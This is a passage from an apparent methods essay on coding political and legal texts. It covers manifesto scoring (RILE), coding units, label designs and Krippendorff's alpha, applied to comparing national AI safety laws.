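Coding more sentences reduces only the errors that vary from one sentence to the next. Using more coders also reduces the effect of each coder's personal habits. Neither removes mistakes that all the coders share, or the pull towards the centre. High agreement between coders doesn't rule out bias either. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) show in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that the common practice of improving a codebook until agreement passes some threshold, then ignoring the remaining disagreements, can produce severely biased estimates.

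### Many cheap readings

Researchers who can't afford a second expert coder can use many people with less expertise instead. Benoit and colleagues tried this on the 18,263 sentences in 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010. They dropped the 56 categories, which they thought impossible to explain clearly to untrained workers. Readers instead decided whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then placed it on a five-point scale.

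Benoit and colleagues first had six experts code the same 5,444 sentences, and found that a simple scheme does not guarantee agreement. All six chose the same policy area for only 35 percent of the sentences. The reported kappa for the choice of policy area is 0.93, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of the experts' choices. Based on the counts in that table, two experts picked at random would agree on about 68 percent of sentences, which gives a kappa of about 0.46.

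Scores for whole manifestos were much more reliable. The experts' combined scores for economic policy had a correlation of 0.91 with independent surveys in which political scientists placed the same parties. For social policy, the correlation was just over 0.8. This is good evidence that averaging removes a lot of noise, at least with several coders and a simple scheme. It does not rule out the pull towards the centre, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged. A study of convergence must measure the distances between countries accurately, as well as their order.

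Benoit and colleagues then paid 1,488 online workers in 49 countries for 215,107 judgments. Workers had to answer eight of ten test questions correctly before they could start, and the system removed them if their accuracy on further hidden test questions fell below 80 percent. They saw sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side, and were not told which manifesto each sentence came from. This should have reduced the influence of party names, although a sentence's content can still reveal its party.

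For six of the manifestos, they collected at least 20 judgments per sentence to see how many they needed. About 15 workers matched the precision of the expert panel, but most of the improvement came with the first five. The resulting party positions agreed closely with the experts' and showed Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997.

The low cost also lets researchers repeat the whole exercise. Workers coded eight parties' immigration policies in five hours for $360. Two months later, Benoit and colleagues ran the same job again, and the two sets of party positions correlated at 0.93. They also had workers code a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies in six languages. The scores in different languages correlated at between 0.92 and 0.96, which is encouraging for comparisons between countries.

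Benoit and colleagues say their method works only if the workers are not biased in the same direction. Their test questions could not fully check this, because the questions used sentences on which the experts had been unanimous. A worker could pass by coding these easy sentences correctly and still misread ambiguous ones in the same way as the other workers.

Laws would also be harder to divide into small coding tasks, since their provisions rely on definitions and annexes elsewhere in the text. Readers who saw only two sentences on either side of a passage would all lack that information, and averaging the answers of more readers would not supply it.

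## Which manifesto problems would remain even if every coder were perfect?

To train coders, Volkens reprints part of the 1983 programme of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance, a partnership of two centrist parties, with the correct code beside each of its 107 quasi-sentences. Even if a trainee reproduced every code, the extract would score about 22 on RILE, well to the right. The main reason is that 29 of the quasi-sentences fall into two categories that RILE counts as right-wing. One is "Political Authority", which covers general claims that a party is fit to govern and general attacks on its opponents' competence. The other is "Social Harmony", which includes the Alliance's appeals for an end to confrontation. If RILE counted those 29 quasi-sentences on neither side, the score would be about −5.

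More training or more coders would not change this result, because the coders followed the codebook. The same is true of several other well-known problems with manifesto data, and each could recur in a study of AI rules.

### Emphasis and position

The project's percentages measure how much a party says about a subject, and saliency theory treats this as a sign of what the party wants. That is plausible for some subjects, such as corruption, which no party openly supports. But parties openly disagree about other subjects, and the scheme has opposing categories for some of them, such as protectionism and European integration.

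Lowe and colleagues list 17 categories with no natural opposite in the scheme, including democracy, law and order, and technology. Environmental protection has no direct opposite either, although parties disagree about it. Lowe and colleagues quote the Danish Liberal Party's 1988 manifesto, which said that environmental policy should not leave Danish companies worse off than their foreign competitors. Even a perfect coder has no code for opposing environmental rules, and coding the statement as "Environmental Protection" would make the party look greener.

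Lowe and colleagues recommend a scheme with only opposing categories, perhaps plus a neutral one for each subject. Gemenis and Dinas (2010), in *Confrontation still?*, applied a method based on direct disagreement to Greece, where the project's scores showed parties repeatedly leapfrogging one another between elections.

AI safety resembles environmental protection in this respect. No government says it wants dangerous AI, but governments disagree about whether to bind companies by law. Separate codes for supporting, opposing and neutrally mentioning compulsory testing would show that disagreement, which a single "AI safety" code would hide.

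The amount of text is still a useful measure of priority. Lowe and colleagues add up the statements on both sides of an issue and take the logarithm of their share of the manifesto. On the four issues they checked, experts' independent ratings of how important the issue was to each party also tended to be higher for parties with higher scores. A study of AI strategies could likewise report separately how much attention a government gives to testing and whether it wants testing to be compulsory.

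### Shares that add up to 100

A party or government that writes more about one subject lowers the percentage of its text devoted to every other subject. Suppose country A's 2026 AI strategy keeps all the text of its 2023 edition and adds 200 statements about skills. The percentage for every other subject would fall, even though the country removed nothing.

| Subject | 2023 | Share | 2026 | Share |
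|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI models | 40 | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Research funding | 60 | 30% | 60 | 15% |
| Skills | 100 | 50% | 300 | 75% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 400 | 100% |

If country B's strategies devoted 10 percent to testing in both years, the gap between the two countries has fallen from ten points to zero, even though neither has changed its policy on testing.

RILE has the same weakness. Even text that fits no category moves the score towards zero, as Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012) point out in *How to scale coded text units without bias*.

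Dividing by only the right-wing and left-wing statements, which gives (R − L) / (R + L), stops text on other subjects from affecting the score. But a manifesto with no left-wing statements then gets the maximum score whether it has one right-wing statement or 500.

Lowe and colleagues propose a scale based on the logarithm of the ratio instead:

position = log[(R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)]

The added halves prevent division by zero and make scores from very small counts more stable. The logarithm reflects the idea that readers respond to proportional changes. If a party's last manifesto had 50 sentences in favour of European integration and 20 against, one more sentence against would lower the ratio by about 5 percent, and readers would hardly notice. If the earlier figures were 10 and 4, one more sentence against would lower the ratio by 20 percent and look more like a change of policy.

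Suppose that country A makes 40 statements on testing, of which 30 support making it compulsory and 10 oppose this. The three scales can then be applied with supporting statements as R and opposing ones as L. The last two rows show other possible strategies.

| For | Against | All statements | 100 × (R − L) / N | (R − L) / (R + L) | Log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
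| 30 | 10 | 400 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 40 | 0 | 200 | 20 | 1 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 |

The new chapter on skills does not affect scores on the log scale, which also separates the strategy with 40 supporting statements from the one with a single supporting statement. But the scale places the strategy with one statement slightly above a strategy with 30 statements for and 10 against, so a score based on so little text means almost nothing without its margin of error. This is why Lowe and colleagues publish confidence intervals with their scores.

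Statutes pose a more basic problem. A strategy may discuss the case for and against compulsory testing, but a law that requires testing rarely contains provisions against it. L is then zero, and the log scale measures only how many provisions the drafters used. A law that sets out a duty in 4 provisions would score 2.20, and one that uses 40 provisions for the same duty would score 4.39. For statutes, researchers would do better to record what the duty requires and whom it binds than to count provisions on any of these scales.

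Budge and McDonald (2012) replied for the Manifesto Project in *Conceptualising and measuring 'centrism' correctly on the Left–Right scale (RILE)* that the log scale had grave problems and the project's own formula was sound. They also denied that RILE makes parties look too moderate, pointing out that researchers have used the project's data to correct the same fault in other measures, including expert surveys.

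Later evidence suggests that changing the formula does not remove the pull towards the centre. Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, used the log scale to compare manifesto scores with the positions that members of parliament in 17 EU countries gave for themselves. On a measure that reaches 1 only if two sources give identical numbers, agreement with the politicians' answers was 0.87 for expert surveys and 0.36 for manifestos. The manifesto scores made parties at both ends look more moderate than their politicians' answers did. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers converted the log scale to run from 0 to 100, since a few extreme manifestos can squeeze the other scores together.

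Parties may also present themselves as more moderate than they are, and Ecker and colleagues note that manifestos are the most strategic of the three sources. A score that accurately describes a manifesto could therefore misrepresent the party's position. National AI strategies are also public documents, written partly to attract investors or reassure voters, and even a perfect coder can only record what they contain.

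Since the choice of scale can affect the result, a study should test its finding with more than one. Dinas and Gemenis complain in *Measuring Parties' Ideological Positions with Manifesto Data* that users of manifesto data seldom do this unless they are proposing a new method.

### Categories that age

Hansen (2008), in *Back to the archives?*, objects that the project developed its categories from British manifestos about thirty years earlier and then applied them to every other country. The project still uses the same 56 main categories. None is specifically about immigration, so coders have to spread statements about it across categories such as national way of life, multiculturalism and minority groups.

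The defence of fixed categories is that a long time series needs them. Volkens's handbook forbids coders to create a category without consulting the supervisor, because doing so could destroy the comparability of the data.

A high share of uncodeable text can be a sign that the categories fit badly. Hansen reports that coders could not classify 30.2 percent of the text in Danish manifestos from 1945 to 2001, compared with 6.1 percent in the rest of the dataset. Two members of the project, Holmstedt and Schou, argued in 1987 that this text concerned matters peculiar to Denmark. Hansen doubts this explanation, since the figure was only 7.7 percent for Israel and 0.5 percent for Turkey, and both countries' politics differ more from the rest of Western Europe's than Denmark's do.

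A low share is little reassurance, because the handbook tells coders to find a category if at all possible, and they can therefore put new subjects into old categories. Suppose researchers wrote an AI codebook in 2021 with a code for "transparency". California's 2025 act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Another jurisdiction might require chatbots to tell users that they are not human. A careful coder would put both rules under "transparency", and the study would find that the two jurisdictions had converged.

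AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, raise the same problem. In a "human oversight" code written for software that recommends whom to hire, oversight would mean that a person reviews each decision. A rule for agents might require only that someone can stop them, which is a much weaker requirement, but it would receive the same code.

Subcategories would help here, because the new rules belong under the old headings. When no old heading fits, researchers have to write a new code and apply it to the earlier documents too. That would be very expensive for thousands of manifestos, but it is practical for many studies of AI law because they cover far fewer documents. If researchers also keep the old codes, they can see how much of a trend depends on the change in coding.

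### When the right document is missing

When a programme was missing, the handbook allowed substitutes, even newspaper summaries, and Hansen found some odd ones among the Danish documents. The Liberals' "manifesto" for 1964 was a speech by a politician who did not lead the party, circulated in one constituency. The text for the left-wing Unity List in 1994 came from a local election in Copenhagen the year before. For the Justice Party in 1953, the project used a selection of the party's policies made by a think tank of the rival Social Democrats, with some of the think tank's comments.

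The resulting scores placed the Progress Party in the centre in 1973, although most students of Danish politics would put it on the right. Budge and Klingemann, two of the project's leading members, had judged the Danish positions "quite plausible", but Hansen points out that their assessment left out every party founded after 1960. He blames both the choice of documents and the coding, but his evidence does not show how much each contributed.

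The cause is clearer in Greece. Kostas Gemenis found in 2012 that the project had coded leaders' speeches for some elections, and that these made the Greek communists look right-wing. Benoit and colleagues agree that the main reason was the number of statements coded under "Political Authority" and "Social Harmony", which are naturally common in a leader's speech. The same two categories moved the British Alliance to the right. When Benoit and colleagues used a log scale limited to economic policy, many Greek parties moved to more believable positions, even though the documents were the same.

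Ecker and colleagues found a smaller problem across their 17 countries. Scores based on leaders' speeches did not differ clearly from those based on manifestos in how well they matched the politicians' own positions. Scores that the project had interpolated from the surrounding elections matched worst, with a mismatch about 12 points larger on a 100-point scale.

Comparing one country's AI strategy with another's statute can be misleading. Strategies usually devote many pages to economic growth and national leadership, while statutes consist largely of definitions, duties and procedures. Suppose a researcher codes country A's strategy in 2023 and its new AI act in 2026, but codes country B's AI act in both years. A's score for compulsory duties will rise, and some of that change is real. But its score for economic growth will also fall towards B's, because statutes seldom discuss growth.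 Researchers can avoid this by comparing strategies with strategies and statutes with statutes.

A law firm's English summary of a Korean or Chinese law is a poor substitute for the law, because it probably concentrates on what matters to foreign clients. Filling gaps between dates by interpolation is also riskier for laws than for party positions. If a country had no testing duty in 2023 and adopted one in 2026, linear interpolation would wrongly credit it with a third of a duty in 2024.

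### One scale for every country

Researchers often use RILE to compare parties in different countries and decades. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013), in *Estimating party positions across countries and time*, observe that such comparisons assume a score means the same thing in every election, and that little is known about whether it does. Parties write each manifesto for a particular election, and the issues of the day affect what they stress. Some codes also differ in meaning between countries by design. The handbook's category for special foreign relationships refers to former colonies in British manifestos and to the rest of Scandinavia in Swedish ones.

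*The validity of the RILE left-right index* proposes a test of whether the scale's 26 categories measure one left-right dimension. If they do, the data should show the patterns of association that the index relies on. Other researchers have tried to adjust the scores for each election, and *Assessing the validity of the Manifesto Common Space Scores* found that one such set of scores agreed better than RILE with other measures of party positions.

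Left and right do seem to mean fairly similar things in different countries. *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions* used descriptions of imaginary parties to check whether experts in different countries understand the economic scale in the same way. Correcting for the differences hardly changed the results. The original and corrected scores correlated at 0.992, though individual parties' positions shifted more in comparisons between regions. This supports the use of expert surveys, but it does not show that adding up 26 categories of text measures the same thing.

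A "strictness" index for AI regimes would rest on a newer and less familiar idea, and the total could hide what each country is strict about. In this example, the index is the average of two scores from 0 to 100:

| | A, 2023 | A, 2026 | B, 2023 | B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Control of online content | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Strictness index | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

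The gap in the index has fallen from 20 points to zero. Yet the countries are as far apart as before on safety testing, and the gap on content has doubled from 40 points to 80. Researchers should report the separate scores first and combine them only if countries that are strict in one area tend to be strict in the others. They could also ask experts from each country to rate the same imaginary AI laws, to check whether they all mean the same thing by "strict".

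A high agreement score would reveal none of these problems. It measures how consistently coders applied the same codebook to the same documents, not whether the researchers chose the right documents, wrote suitable categories or combined the codes sensibly.

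## What should count as one unit, and should it get one code or several?

Before coders can assign codes, someone has to divide the text into units, and this step alone can change a study's result. For example, Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties in separate lettered points: (a) evaluate their models, (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks, (c) record and report serious incidents, and (d) maintain adequate cybersecurity. Depending on how a study defines a unit, Article 55(1) could count as eight units or as a small part of one.

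| Coding unit | What sets the boundaries | Units in Article 55(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-sentence | A coder's judgment of what makes a separate statement | Four to eight |
| Natural sentence | Punctuation | Four |
| Legal provision | The law's own numbering | One, or four if lettered points count |
| Whole document | The publication | Part of one, along with 112 other articles |

The number of quasi-sentences varies between coders because one may treat assessing a risk and mitigating it as two statements and another as one.

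### Quasi-sentences and natural sentences

Splitting a sentence that contains two pledges, as the Manifesto Project does, can change a party's left-right score (RILE). If the pledges are to cut taxes on business and to shrink the army, a coder who splits the sentence records one right-wing statement and one left-wing statement, which cancel out. A coder who must give the whole sentence one code will move the score left or right.

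But splitting requires judgment. *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) discusses a sentence from the Australian National Party's 2001 manifesto that supports both sustainable production and environmental sustainability. The project's coder kept it whole and coded it as "Environmental Protection". Another coder could reasonably have split it and coded the first half as "Productivity", so that only half of the passage counted as environmental. The project tests trainees on both dividing and coding texts, and those who do especially badly repeat the test after correction.

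Däubler and colleagues examined whether natural sentences, which are defined by punctuation, could replace quasi-sentences. They recorded 8,481 quasi-sentences, and the natural sentence containing each one, from manifestos in which the project's coders had marked the units and codes by hand. *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011) gives the rules for identifying natural sentences. A sentence ends at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, but not at a colon, and each bullet point counts as a sentence. These rules still required a little judgment, for example when only line breaks separated the items in a list.

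They concluded that quasi-sentences added no valuable information about a party's policies, while natural sentences removed disagreement about where units begin and end. One reason may be that coders leave most sentences whole. In an excerpt from the British Liberal Democrats' 1999 manifesto for the European elections, another project had counted 112 quasi-sentences in 83 natural sentences. Each split adds at least one unit, so at least 54 of the 83 sentences stayed whole. Splitting a sentence also makes little difference if both halves get the same code.

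Some of the old paper copies had no boundary marks, and in others the number of codes in the margin did not match the number of marked units. Däubler and colleagues could therefore reproduce the project's published percentages closely but not exactly. Researchers who code AI laws should save the unit boundaries together with the codes so that others can check their work.

More recently, Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, trained a model to divide manifestos from 41 countries into quasi-sentences and code them at the same time. They counted a statement as correct only if both its boundaries and its code matched the human coder's. The model's F1 score, which falls when it misses statements or adds wrong ones, was 40.7 out of 100 when it had to find the boundaries itself and 48.6 when it received the correct ones.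 But the correlation between its left-right scores for whole manifestos and those based on human coding was almost the same in both cases, at 0.74 and 0.75.

Boundaries therefore matter a good deal for single statements but very little for RILE, at least in this test. That supports using natural sentences as units in a study that needs only an overall score for a long document, such as a national AI strategy. But a study of AI law often depends on one duty in one provision, where no other errors can cancel out a mistake.

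### What legal texts add

Natural sentences also fit statutes less well. Punctuation divides Article 55(1) into four points, but under the 2011 instructions, coders normally attach the opening words of a list only to the first item. Points (b) to (d) would then have no subject, so a coder who read point (d) alone would not learn who must maintain cybersecurity. Researchers can solve this by repeating the opening words before every point.

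Coders also need a rule for how much of the surrounding text they may read. For manifestos, the amount of context seems to matter little. In their crowd-sourcing study, Benoit and colleagues had experts code sentences in their original order and then, about a year later, in random order. The party positions from the two rounds correlated at 0.98.

Understanding one article of a law may require reading another dozens of articles away. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA, its archive of AI laws and policies, explains that coders tag each segment of a law as if it stood alone, ignoring definitions and cross-references except when deciding whether the segment concerns AI at all. This is presumably faster and makes coders more consistent. But a coder who followed this rule could not record that the European Commission can fine companies for breaching Article 55 of the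 EU AI Act, because the fines are in Article 101.

Some parts of a law do not impose duties. The AI Act begins with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its aims and reasoning. If coders treated recitals and articles alike, an explanation of why incident reporting is useful would count as much as the duty to report. AGORA's coders mark explanatory preambles as non-operative, meaning they have no practical effect. A study of duties should do the same. A study of which dangers governments worry about could include the recitals, as long as it codes them separately, because many countries' laws have no such preamble.

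Exceptions are easy to miscode because they use the vocabulary of the duty they limit. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation. Its second paragraph exempts certain open-source models, then adds that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A coder who tagged every sentence about documentation would count the exemption and its limit as two more signs of a strict documentation rule. Coders should instead record each exception with the duty it modifies, as part of who must comply.

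Using whole documents as units avoids most of these problems, because the definitions, exceptions and penalties are usually in the same law, but it creates others. If a law contains binding rules for hospitals and voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable models, a coder could correctly code the document as both "binding" and "frontier models", and a reader of the data might wrongly conclude that the law binds frontier developers.

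Long documents also tend to look alike. AGORA gives a document every tag that applies to at least one of its segments, so a longer law has more chances to receive each tag. Two very long laws could share most of their tags even if they have few duties in common. The boundaries of a document can also be unclear. AGORA splits the annual US defence authorisation act, a huge law with scattered provisions on AI, into several documents.

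The provision is probably the best starting unit for comparing legal duties, with coders allowed to read the rest of the law. Its boundaries are public, so any researcher can find them. But they also reflect each country's drafting habits, and the number of codes allowed per provision determines how much those habits affect the result.

### One code for each unit

Giving each unit only one code has practical advantages. The percentages for the codes add up to 100, and agreement is simple to calculate because two coders either choose the same code for a unit or they don't. Coders also have to decide what each unit is mainly about, which is useful in a study of what governments emphasise.

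Choosing a single code is hard when a passage does two things. Even the Manifesto Project's trained coders sometimes broke the rules and wrote two codes beside one quasi-sentence. Researchers recording these codes for the study of natural sentences entered only the first in the main field and both in a separate remarks field.

Giving each article of a law only one code can make countries with the same rules look different. Suppose country A requires model evaluation and incident reporting in a single article, while country B puts the same two duties in separate articles. A's coder has to drop one of the duties, while B's coder records both.

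The Jaccard index, which Benoit includes in his slides on comparing texts, measures how far two sets of codes overlap:

J = a / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of codes that both countries have, b is the number that only A has, and c is the number that only B has.

| Coding of each article | A's codes | B's codes | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code | Evaluation | Evaluation, reporting | 1 / (1 + 0 + 1) = 1/2 |
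| Several codes | Evaluation, reporting | Evaluation, reporting | 2 / (2 + 0 + 0) = 1 |

The index is still 1/2 if A's coder keeps reporting and drops evaluation. The result can be even worse for two countries that both cover evaluation and reporting in a single article. If one coder chooses evaluation and the other chooses reporting, the overlap between two identical laws is zero.

Suppose that in 2026 A moves incident reporting into its own article without changing the duty's wording. Under single-label coding, its overlap with B rises from 1/2 to 1. A researcher would report that the two countries had converged, although companies in both have the same duties as before.

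The measured similarity also depends on the formula. Benoit's slides also give the cosine measure, which for yes-or-no codes is a / √[(a + b)(a + c)]. With one code per article, the cosine similarity of A and B is 0.71 instead of 0.5. Holzinger had to choose whether to count features that both countries in a pair lacked as matches. If codes that neither country has count as matches, the result depends on the length of the codebook. A and B would match on 90 percent of a codebook with 10 codes and on 99 percent of one with 77, such as AGORA's.

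### Several codes for each unit

With multi-label coding, A's article gets a code for each of its two duties. Moving one duty to a new article then leaves A's set of codes unchanged, so the move no longer creates false convergence.

That works only if the study compares which codes each country has. If it compares percentages of articles, drafting style affects the result again. Evaluation and reporting each appear in 100 percent of A's relevant articles and 50 percent of B's, a gap of 50 points on each code, although the duties are identical. The gap would fall to zero if A put the two duties in separate articles.

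Percentages also become harder to interpret, because they no longer have a fixed total. In A, the two codes add up to 200 percent. Dividing by the number of codes instead of the number of articles would bring the total back to 100 percent and give both countries 50 percent for each duty. But then any new code would reduce the share of the others, as in single-label coding.

Coders may also overlook codes that apply. A blank is obviously a mistake in single-label coding, but in multi-label coding it can mean that the coder either rejected the code or never thought of it. Suppose four codes apply to a provision and a coder has a 90 percent chance of noticing each. If omissions are independent, the coder has a 66 percent chance of noticing all four. If two such coders each code one of two identical laws, about 81 percent of the applicable codes will be recorded for both laws and 99 percent for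 at least one. The laws will then have a Jaccard index of about 0.82 instead of 1.

A long codebook also creates more opportunities to add a code by mistake. If four of 77 codes apply to each provision, a coder who wrongly assigns each of the other 73 codes 2 percent of the time will add about one and a half false codes per provision on average. Requiring an explicit yes or no for each code should reduce omissions, but it takes longer. Reliability is also harder to measure, since two coders may agree on three codes and differ on a fourth.

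A set of codes also does not show how the codes relate to one another. A provision coded "model evaluation" and "reporting to an authority" might require companies to send their evaluation results to the government. Or it might, like Article 55, require them to report incidents but only to document their adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Subject codes also don't show how strong the rules are. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied an adapted version of AGORA's codes to passages from 44 American and Chinese documents, making several entries for a passage that covered several categories. They judged the overlap in concern about transparency towards users to be strong. Their evidence included both a voluntary risk management framework from the American standards agency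 NIST and China's binding 2021 regulations on recommendation algorithms. Shared concern was what mattered for their purpose, which was to find subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, but a study of companies' duties would have to distinguish binding texts from voluntary ones.

### Separate questions about each duty

Coders can record those differences with facets, which are separate questions applied to every duty, each with its own list of answers. They choose one answer per question, as in single-label coding, but recording one feature of a duty does not prevent them from recording the others.

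Article 55(1) shows how the three designs differ. Suppose a codebook has codes for model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. With one code for the whole paragraph, a coder might choose model evaluation because it comes first, and the other three duties would disappear. With several codes allowed, all four would appear. With facets, the coder fills in a separate record for each duty. Two of them would look like this:

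| Question | Model evaluation, point (a) | Incident reporting, point (c) | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same providers | Opening words, with Articles 3 and 51 |
| What triggers the duty? | The model's classification as posing systemic risk | A serious incident | Article 51 for (a); point (c) and Article 3 for (c) |
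| What must they do? | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Record incidents and report them to the AI Office | The lettered point |
| How binding is it? | Mandatory | Mandatory | "Shall" in the opening words |
| How can authorities enforce it? | Fines from the Commission | Fines from the Commission | Article 101 |

A coder can fully answer only the third question from the lettered point alone. This is the main reason facets take a lot of work to apply to laws, and why coders who use them must be allowed to read other articles.

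Facets also let researchers identify in what respect two rules are similar. Under a single code for incident reporting, Article 55 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act match completely. With facets, the result depends on how detailed the answers are. If the answers are broad, such as "frontier developers", "serious incident" and "financial penalty", the rules match on all five questions. If the answers also include the computing threshold and the exact list of incidents, the rules match on only three, because California's threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the two laws list different incidents. With these detailed answers, a study that requires all five to match would score the rules' similarity as zero.

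Researchers should therefore choose the level of detail before they see the results, and be cautious about averaging the answers. Suppose two countries have the same rule, but it is mandatory in one and voluntary in the other. If their other four answers match, they would score 80 percent, although companies in the second country may ignore the rule. Voluntary rules also seldom carry fines, so the same difference would often count twice, under both bindingness and enforcement. Reporting each question separately avoids this problem.

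Coders seem to agree more when they have fewer answers to choose from. In Benoit and colleagues' crowd-sourcing study, the kappa for experts' placements of sentences on a policy scale was 0.56 with three positions (left, neutral and right) and 0.41 with five. These figures are rough because experts who chose different policy areas for the same sentence then used different scales. A codebook for AI laws can reduce this problem by asking every question about every duty and allowing "not stated" as an answer.

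Breaking a decision into steps may not help much by itself. Li and Fang asked four of the cheaper language models in their benchmark to choose a policy domain before choosing one of the 56 codes. This raised the share of codes that matched the human coder's by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. Even when the models were given the correct domain and only its codes, they matched the human coder in just 50 to 55 percent of cases, so much of the difficulty lay in telling apart codes within the same domain. A facet with only four levels of bindingness would probably cause similar trouble if the levels were vaguely defined.

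Coders who use facets still have to decide what counts as one duty. Point (c) requires providers to keep track of incidents, document them and report them, which one coder might enter as a single record and another as three. A codebook could say that actions belong together if they have the same actor, trigger and purpose, but coders will sometimes disagree about the purpose. These disagreements matter less if researchers check whether a country has a reporting duty instead of counting its records, because one record and three then give the same result.

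### Matching the design to the question

The design that requires the least coding is sometimes the right one. The table assumes 200 coding units, except in the last row, which assumes 10 whole documents. It also assumes that the codebook has 20 codes or five facets and that the 200 provisions contain 300 separate duties.

| Question about convergence | Suitable design | Coder decisions |
|---|---|---|
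| Are governments' AI strategies giving more similar amounts of attention to the same subjects? | One code per natural sentence | 200 |
| Are countries' laws coming to cover the same subjects? | Several codes per provision | 200 × 20 = 4,000 |
| Are companies' legal duties becoming more alike? | Five facets per duty | 200 + 300 × 5 = 1,700 |
| Are more countries adopting any rule at all on each subject? | Several codes per document | 10 × 20 = 200 |

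The facet design includes one decision per provision to identify its duties. A second coder would double all these figures, and a codebook with 77 codes would raise the second figure to 15,400.

The number of decisions is only a rough guide to the work. Choosing one code from 20 is harder than answering yes or no, and a coder may have to consult another part of the law to answer a question about enforcement. If each yes-or-no decision takes 10 seconds and each decision in the facet design takes a minute, multi-label coding of the 200 provisions will take about 11 hours and faceted coding about 28. Coding whole documents also takes more work than its 200 decisions suggest, because a coder has to read an entire law before answering no.

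Coding facets is worth the extra time for most claims that national AI safety regimes are converging, because such claims are usually about what companies must do. Researchers can also turn the detailed records into broader codes later, by ignoring the answers on actors and enforcement and listing only the subjects each law covers. If they had recorded only the subjects, coders would have to reread the laws to find out whom they bind.

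## What does Krippendorff's alpha measure, and when does it mislead?

Suppose two coders read the same ten provisions of an AI law and record whether each is binding or voluntary. Both choose "binding" for four provisions and "voluntary" for three, and they split on the other three. They agree on 70 percent, but with only two answers available, coders who never opened the law would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha compares the coders' disagreement with what chance would produce:

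α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the coders never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they disagree more often than that.

### Working out alpha by hand

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) starts from a coincidence table, which counts pairs of codes. Each provision enters the table twice, once in each order, so the order of the coders doesn't matter. The four provisions that both coders called binding add eight to the top left cell, and each provision they coded differently adds one to each of the two mixed cells.

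| | Binding | Voluntary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Voluntary | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The mixed cells hold 6 of the 20 entries, so Dₒ is 0.30. To find Dₑ, imagine writing all 20 codes on slips of paper and drawing two. The chance of drawing "binding" and then "voluntary" is 11/20 × 9/19, and the reverse order is equally likely:

Dₑ = (2 × 11 × 9) / (20 × 19) = 198/380 ≈ 0.52

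α = 1 − 0.30/0.52 ≈ 0.42

The coders disagreed 42 percent less than chance would predict. Alpha compares the coders only with each other, so this figure does not show what share of their codes were right. Alpha can also be very low when agreement looks respectable. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, and alpha is 0.095.

### More coders, missing codes and ordered answers

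In a study of laws in several languages, few coders can read every law. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha as the standard measure partly because it works with any number of coders and with missing data.

With more than two coders, the table includes every pair of codes within each provision. Each pair counts as 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of coders who coded that provision, so that every code counts once. If three coders choose binding, binding and voluntary, they produce six ordered pairs, each counted as 1/2. The provision then adds one to the binding-binding cell and one to each mixed cell. A provision with only one coder adds nothing, because its code has no pair. Krippendorff's example has four coders and 12 units, with 7 of the 48 codes missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only code for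 its unit, so it is left out, and the other 40 give an alpha of 0.743.

Missing codes make alpha misleading when coders skip the cases they find hard. In *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024), two coders assigned intentions to metaphors and reached an alpha of 0.77. The calculation left out 59 of the 360 items because at least one coder had judged them unsuitable for coding, so the 0.77 doesn't reflect any disagreement about which items to exclude.

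Alpha also assumes that the coders worked independently. If a researcher treats repeated runs of one language model as separate coders, a high alpha shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

Some disagreements are worse than others. If a codebook has three levels of bindingness (voluntary, comply or explain, and mandatory), confusing the two ends is a bigger mistake than confusing neighbours. Ordinal alpha allows for this by weighting each disagreement by a squared distance:

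δ² = [(n_c + … + n_k) − (n_c + n_k)/2]²

Here n_c and n_k are the numbers of times coders used the two levels being compared, and the sum also includes any levels between them. Suppose two coders read ten provisions and together use "voluntary" 7 times, "comply or explain" 6 times and "mandatory" 7 times. The distance between neighbouring levels is then 6.5² = 42.25, and the distance between the ends is 13² = 169. Confusing voluntary with mandatory once therefore counts as much as confusing neighbouring levels four times.

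| | Two splits between neighbours | One split between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Alpha, all splits equal | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Alpha, ordinal | 0.86 | 0.73 |

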